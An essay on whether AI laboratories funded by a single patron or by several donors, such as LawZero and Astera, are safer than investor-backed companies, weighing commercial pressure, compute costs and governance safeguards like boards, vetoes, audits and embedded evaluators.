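When OpenAI's founders announced their charity in 2015, they said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ten years later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory in Montréal. At its launch, LawZero said that it had chosen the non-profit form to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Behind both statements is an argument with four premises:

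1. Commercial pressure is a main cause of haste and neglected safety.
2. A laboratory that a patron pays for is free of that pressure.
3. The patron's own wishes do not replace it with something as bad.
4. The laboratory can do without investors until its work becomes dangerous.

If all four are true, the laboratory will be safer than it would be with investors.

### Commercial pressure

People who run AI companies agree that competition makes them hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called that race "very real". The Decoder reported that Bengio told the Financial Times he doubted commercial laboratories such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. He pointed out that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment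 team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

But Amodei's November essay also contains the best recent evidence that a commercial company can slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had been publicly traded for eleven days when he published the essay.

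The six-week pause may postpone danger very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

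The forecasters have more hope for another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The forecasters estimate that keeping it throughout the rapid progress they expect would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters think would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. Each estimated delay is the middle of a very wide range.

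The estimate of two to three days also measures only one benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worth more than the forecast suggests. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company gave anything up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause, but neither offered evidence.

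The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes does not. The airlines Reason discusses also differed enormously in safety, although all of them had to watch their costs. Managers under commercial pressure therefore still have a lot of freedom in how they handle safety.

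Haste also has causes other than investors. The Chernobyl disaster happened at a reactor that had no shareholders. One of Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a patron who believed that would hurry too. Commercial pressure is probably a main cause of neglected safety in AI, but labs freed from it would still fear losing the race.

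### What replaces the investors

A patron removes most of the commercial pressure. Astera's researchers, for example, don't need to prepare a demonstration for the next fundraising round. Some of the pressure can return through the patron's other businesses, as when Musk asked OpenAI's staff to help Tesla, or when Kyutai's patrons bought shares in a company its researchers had started.

Markets sometimes push companies towards safety too, which defenders of patrons tend to overlook. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that almost every time, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. A patron's laboratory also competes for staff, but it may have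 no customers to apply this pressure.

Mowshowitz has two doubts about this. Applicants may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. More seriously, Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy it, and this encourages its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

A large company also has more to lose in court. Under Shavell's theory of judgment-proof defendants, a company worth many billions has good reason to prevent an accident that would cost it $500 million, while a charity that holds only its next year's budget has much less reason to do so.

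Without investors, the patron's own impatience, rivalries and beliefs matter more. A patron may want to see the result before he dies. Halford was the scientist rather than the patron, but this motive was strong enough that he tested his herpes vaccine without regulators because he expected to die before they could approve it.

A lab without investors can still race its rivals. OpenAI competed with Google while it was funded by donations, and Musk left its board after deciding that OpenAI was certain to lose.

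A funder who acts on belief can be harder to dissuade than one who wants a profit. An investor who hears that a release would bring lawsuits has a financial reason to wait. Bartley Madden backed Halford's company partly because it had bypassed the American drug regulator, so a warning about missing safeguards would hardly have deterred him. Astera's rule that researchers must publish their work is much more benign and probably right for most of its research, but it would be dangerous for a patron to keep to such a rule on principle when the work was a design for AGI.

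Defenders of founder-funded labs reasonably reply that a venture fund has to be impatient because it must return its investors' money by a certain date, while a patron may be patient. A patron can also cancel an experiment immediately without explaining the lost revenue to shareholders, and can fund criticism that no company would want, as McCaleb does with Byrnes.

The weakness of this reply is that patrons select themselves. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build do not found laboratories to build it, so those who do will tend to be the optimists, as Bostrom and his colleagues' model predicts. Investors also select themselves, but a company usually has to persuade several of them. A patron-funded laboratory's safety therefore varies more with one person's character. It could be much safer or much more dangerous than a company, depending on how cautious the patron is.

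### The cost of computing

Even a patient patron may not be able to pay for long enough. OpenAI turned to Microsoft when its costs outgrew its donations, and DeepSeek took outside money in 2026 after three years of funding from the profits of its founder's hedge fund. Both needed the money mainly for computing power, which costs more as models become more capable.

At $3 an hour per chip, training a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's AI law, would cost about $830 million. Astera could pay for that out of the $2.6 billion it held at the end of 2024. A run of 10^28 operations would cost about $8.3 billion, more than Astera's assets and McCaleb's estimated $3.9 billion fortune combined. Chips will get cheaper, but a laboratory has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff as well as the final training run.

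If AGI needs that much computing, a founder-funded lab will probably have to find investors just as its work becomes dangerous, so it would be free of them only while its systems could do little harm.

Defenders could answer that AGI may turn out to be cheap enough for a patron to pay for everything, so that the laboratory would never need investors. Carmack suspects that AGI needs a fairly short program, and McCaleb hopes that copying the brain will achieve what scaling alone cannot. But if AGI is that cheap, hundreds of other rich people could afford to build it too. The unilateralist's curse makes it likely that at least one of them would wrongly go ahead, so the caution of any single laboratory would matter much less.

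A laboratory can also take outside money without losing its independence. DeepSeek's investors accepted a five-year lock-up and almost no voting rights, and Safe Superintelligence raised billions from venture funds without promising a product before superintelligence. These deals show that investors can be patient when a founder is famous enough. They also weaken the case for a patron, since they give a founder time to be careful without one, but they do not limit the founder's power.

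### Ways to limit a patron's power

A patron who wants to keep the advantages of patient funding can give up some of his power. The main ways to do this protect against different risks.

| Arrangement | Does the money survive if the patron loses patience? | Does it limit his say over research? | Can it stop dangerous work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable endowment | Yes | Only if he gives up control of the body that holds it | Not by itself |
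| Scientific board he cannot dismiss | No | Yes | Yes, if the members want to |
| Outside reviewers with a veto | No | Only where there is a hazard | Yes |
| Several funders | Partly | Partly | Only if they withdraw their money |
| Published commitments with outside audits | No | Only as far as the commitments go | Only through publicity, unless a law backs them |

An irrevocable endowment continues to fund research regardless of what the patron later thinks of it. Such an endowment let the Howard Hughes Medical Institute offer biologists long appointments, but endowments also protect bad work, as Mary Harriman's did at the Eugenics Record Office.

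Astera has only half of this protection. Its donors cannot take their money back, but McCaleb is president of the foundation that holds it. This kind of work also needs a very large endowment. A laboratory spending $1 billion a year would need $20 billion at the usual payout of 5 per cent, several times McCaleb's fortune.

A scientific board limits the patron if it chooses the researchers, oversees their work and has members he cannot remove. The board of Rockefeller's institute chose the researchers and oversaw their work, and department heads could follow odd results without asking the family. The outside panel at Biosphere 2 could only advise. Its members could not make the managers follow their advice, and when the managers ignored much of it, they voted to dissolve the panel.

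Legal powers may not be enough either. OpenAI's non-profit board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Fan and Nguyen, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, ask whether the unusual governance structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can last while the companies race one another. A patron's laboratory has an advantage here, because its staff hold no shares that a cautious decision could make worthless, though they may still be loyal to the patron.

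A board's membership matters as much as its powers. The scientists who supervised the Eugenics Record Office mostly shared its director's assumptions. An AGI laboratory would therefore need some board members who think the project might be a mistake.

Outside reviewers can be a stronger safeguard if work cannot start without their consent. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a moratorium on certain genetic-engineering experiments planned at Harvard. A review board of local residents, most of them not scientists, heard evidence and recommended that the experiments go ahead with more precautions than the federal guidelines required. The council made those precautions law in 1977. The delay lasted about seven months, and residents, who would have been harmed by an accident, had a say in the decision.

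A veto fails if the laboratory can go elsewhere, as Halford did when he ran his trial on St Kitts without an ethics committee. An AI laboratory could easily move its work by renting computers in another country.

No outside reviewer has such a veto over Astera's AI research. Amodei proposes letting the American government block a model's release, and also its training or use inside a company. Lifland and his colleagues agree, but they expect many disputed decisions because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. Until such a law exists, a patron could write a reviewer's veto into his institute's charter, but he would have to make sure that he could not simply amend the charter to remove it.

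### LawZero and its several funders

Having several funders can protect an institute if none of them can close it alone. If five donors each give a fifth of the budget, refusing one donor's demand puts at most 20 per cent of the institute's income at risk. At LawZero, Bengio is the founder and directs the research, but he raises the money from others.

LawZero's first backers gave it nearly $30 million. According to The Decoder, they included the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In August 2025, LawZero announced a Gates Foundation grant that brought the total to over $35 million (LawZero, 2025).

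The early backers were less independent of one another than that list suggests. According to The Decoder, many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and worry a great deal about AI. Funders who share beliefs and advisers may all lose interest at once.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reported the sum as 300 million Canadian dollars (*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026), but LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount. The full amount is worth a little over 200 million US dollars, around six times the total LawZero had raised by August 2025. If the governments pay in full, LawZero will depend mainly on two funders who are acting together.

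LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, which it says it needs to do its research at scale. So even a non-profit that is not trying to win the race to AGI has had to look far beyond private donors to pay for computing.

The governments have aims of their own. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". In November he and his German counterpart discussed how to build on the investment as part of an alliance on sovereign technology, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). In its launch statement, LawZero promised insulation from government as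 well as market pressures. Its home page now thanks its "government partners" and mentions insulation only from market pressures.

This exchange is not necessarily bad. The two governments can press LawZero jointly only if they agree, and unlike a patron, both answer to legislatures and auditors. But an election could change either government's priorities.

LawZero also has a board, which it announced in January 2026. The chair is Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, and the other five members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Another member, Valérie Pisano, runs Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio founded and that serves as LawZero's operating partner. LawZero (2026) said the board would oversee strategy and protect the mission, but did not say whether the board could dismiss Bengio.

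LawZero does not yet show whether having several funders makes a dangerous laboratory careful. It is building Scientist AI, which is meant to make predictions and monitor other AI systems without pursuing goals of its own. If that works as Bengio hopes, his staff will face fewer hard choices about hazards than staff at a laboratory that builds AI agents.

### Published commitments and audits

If a laboratory writes down which test results would make it delay a model, an outside auditor can check the tests and publish the findings. Without an auditor, the laboratory can easily break that promise. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, to use over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following year and said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

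Anthropic has gone further than most companies by letting in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They are supposed to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that placing evaluators inside AI labs will work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay to apply for one eventually. He compares the likely result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed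 in fraud.

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require every leading company to admit such evaluators. It would stop a company from throwing them out, but it would not close the pay gap.

A patron's laboratory could solve the pay problem more easily, because evaluators could match a charity's salaries much more cheaply than Anthropic's. The patron could also put several years of an auditor's fees into an account he does not control, so that the auditor would not lose income by writing a critical report. Astera could do this for a small part of its budget, but it would first have to replace its general promise to weigh potential harms with specific limits that an auditor could check.
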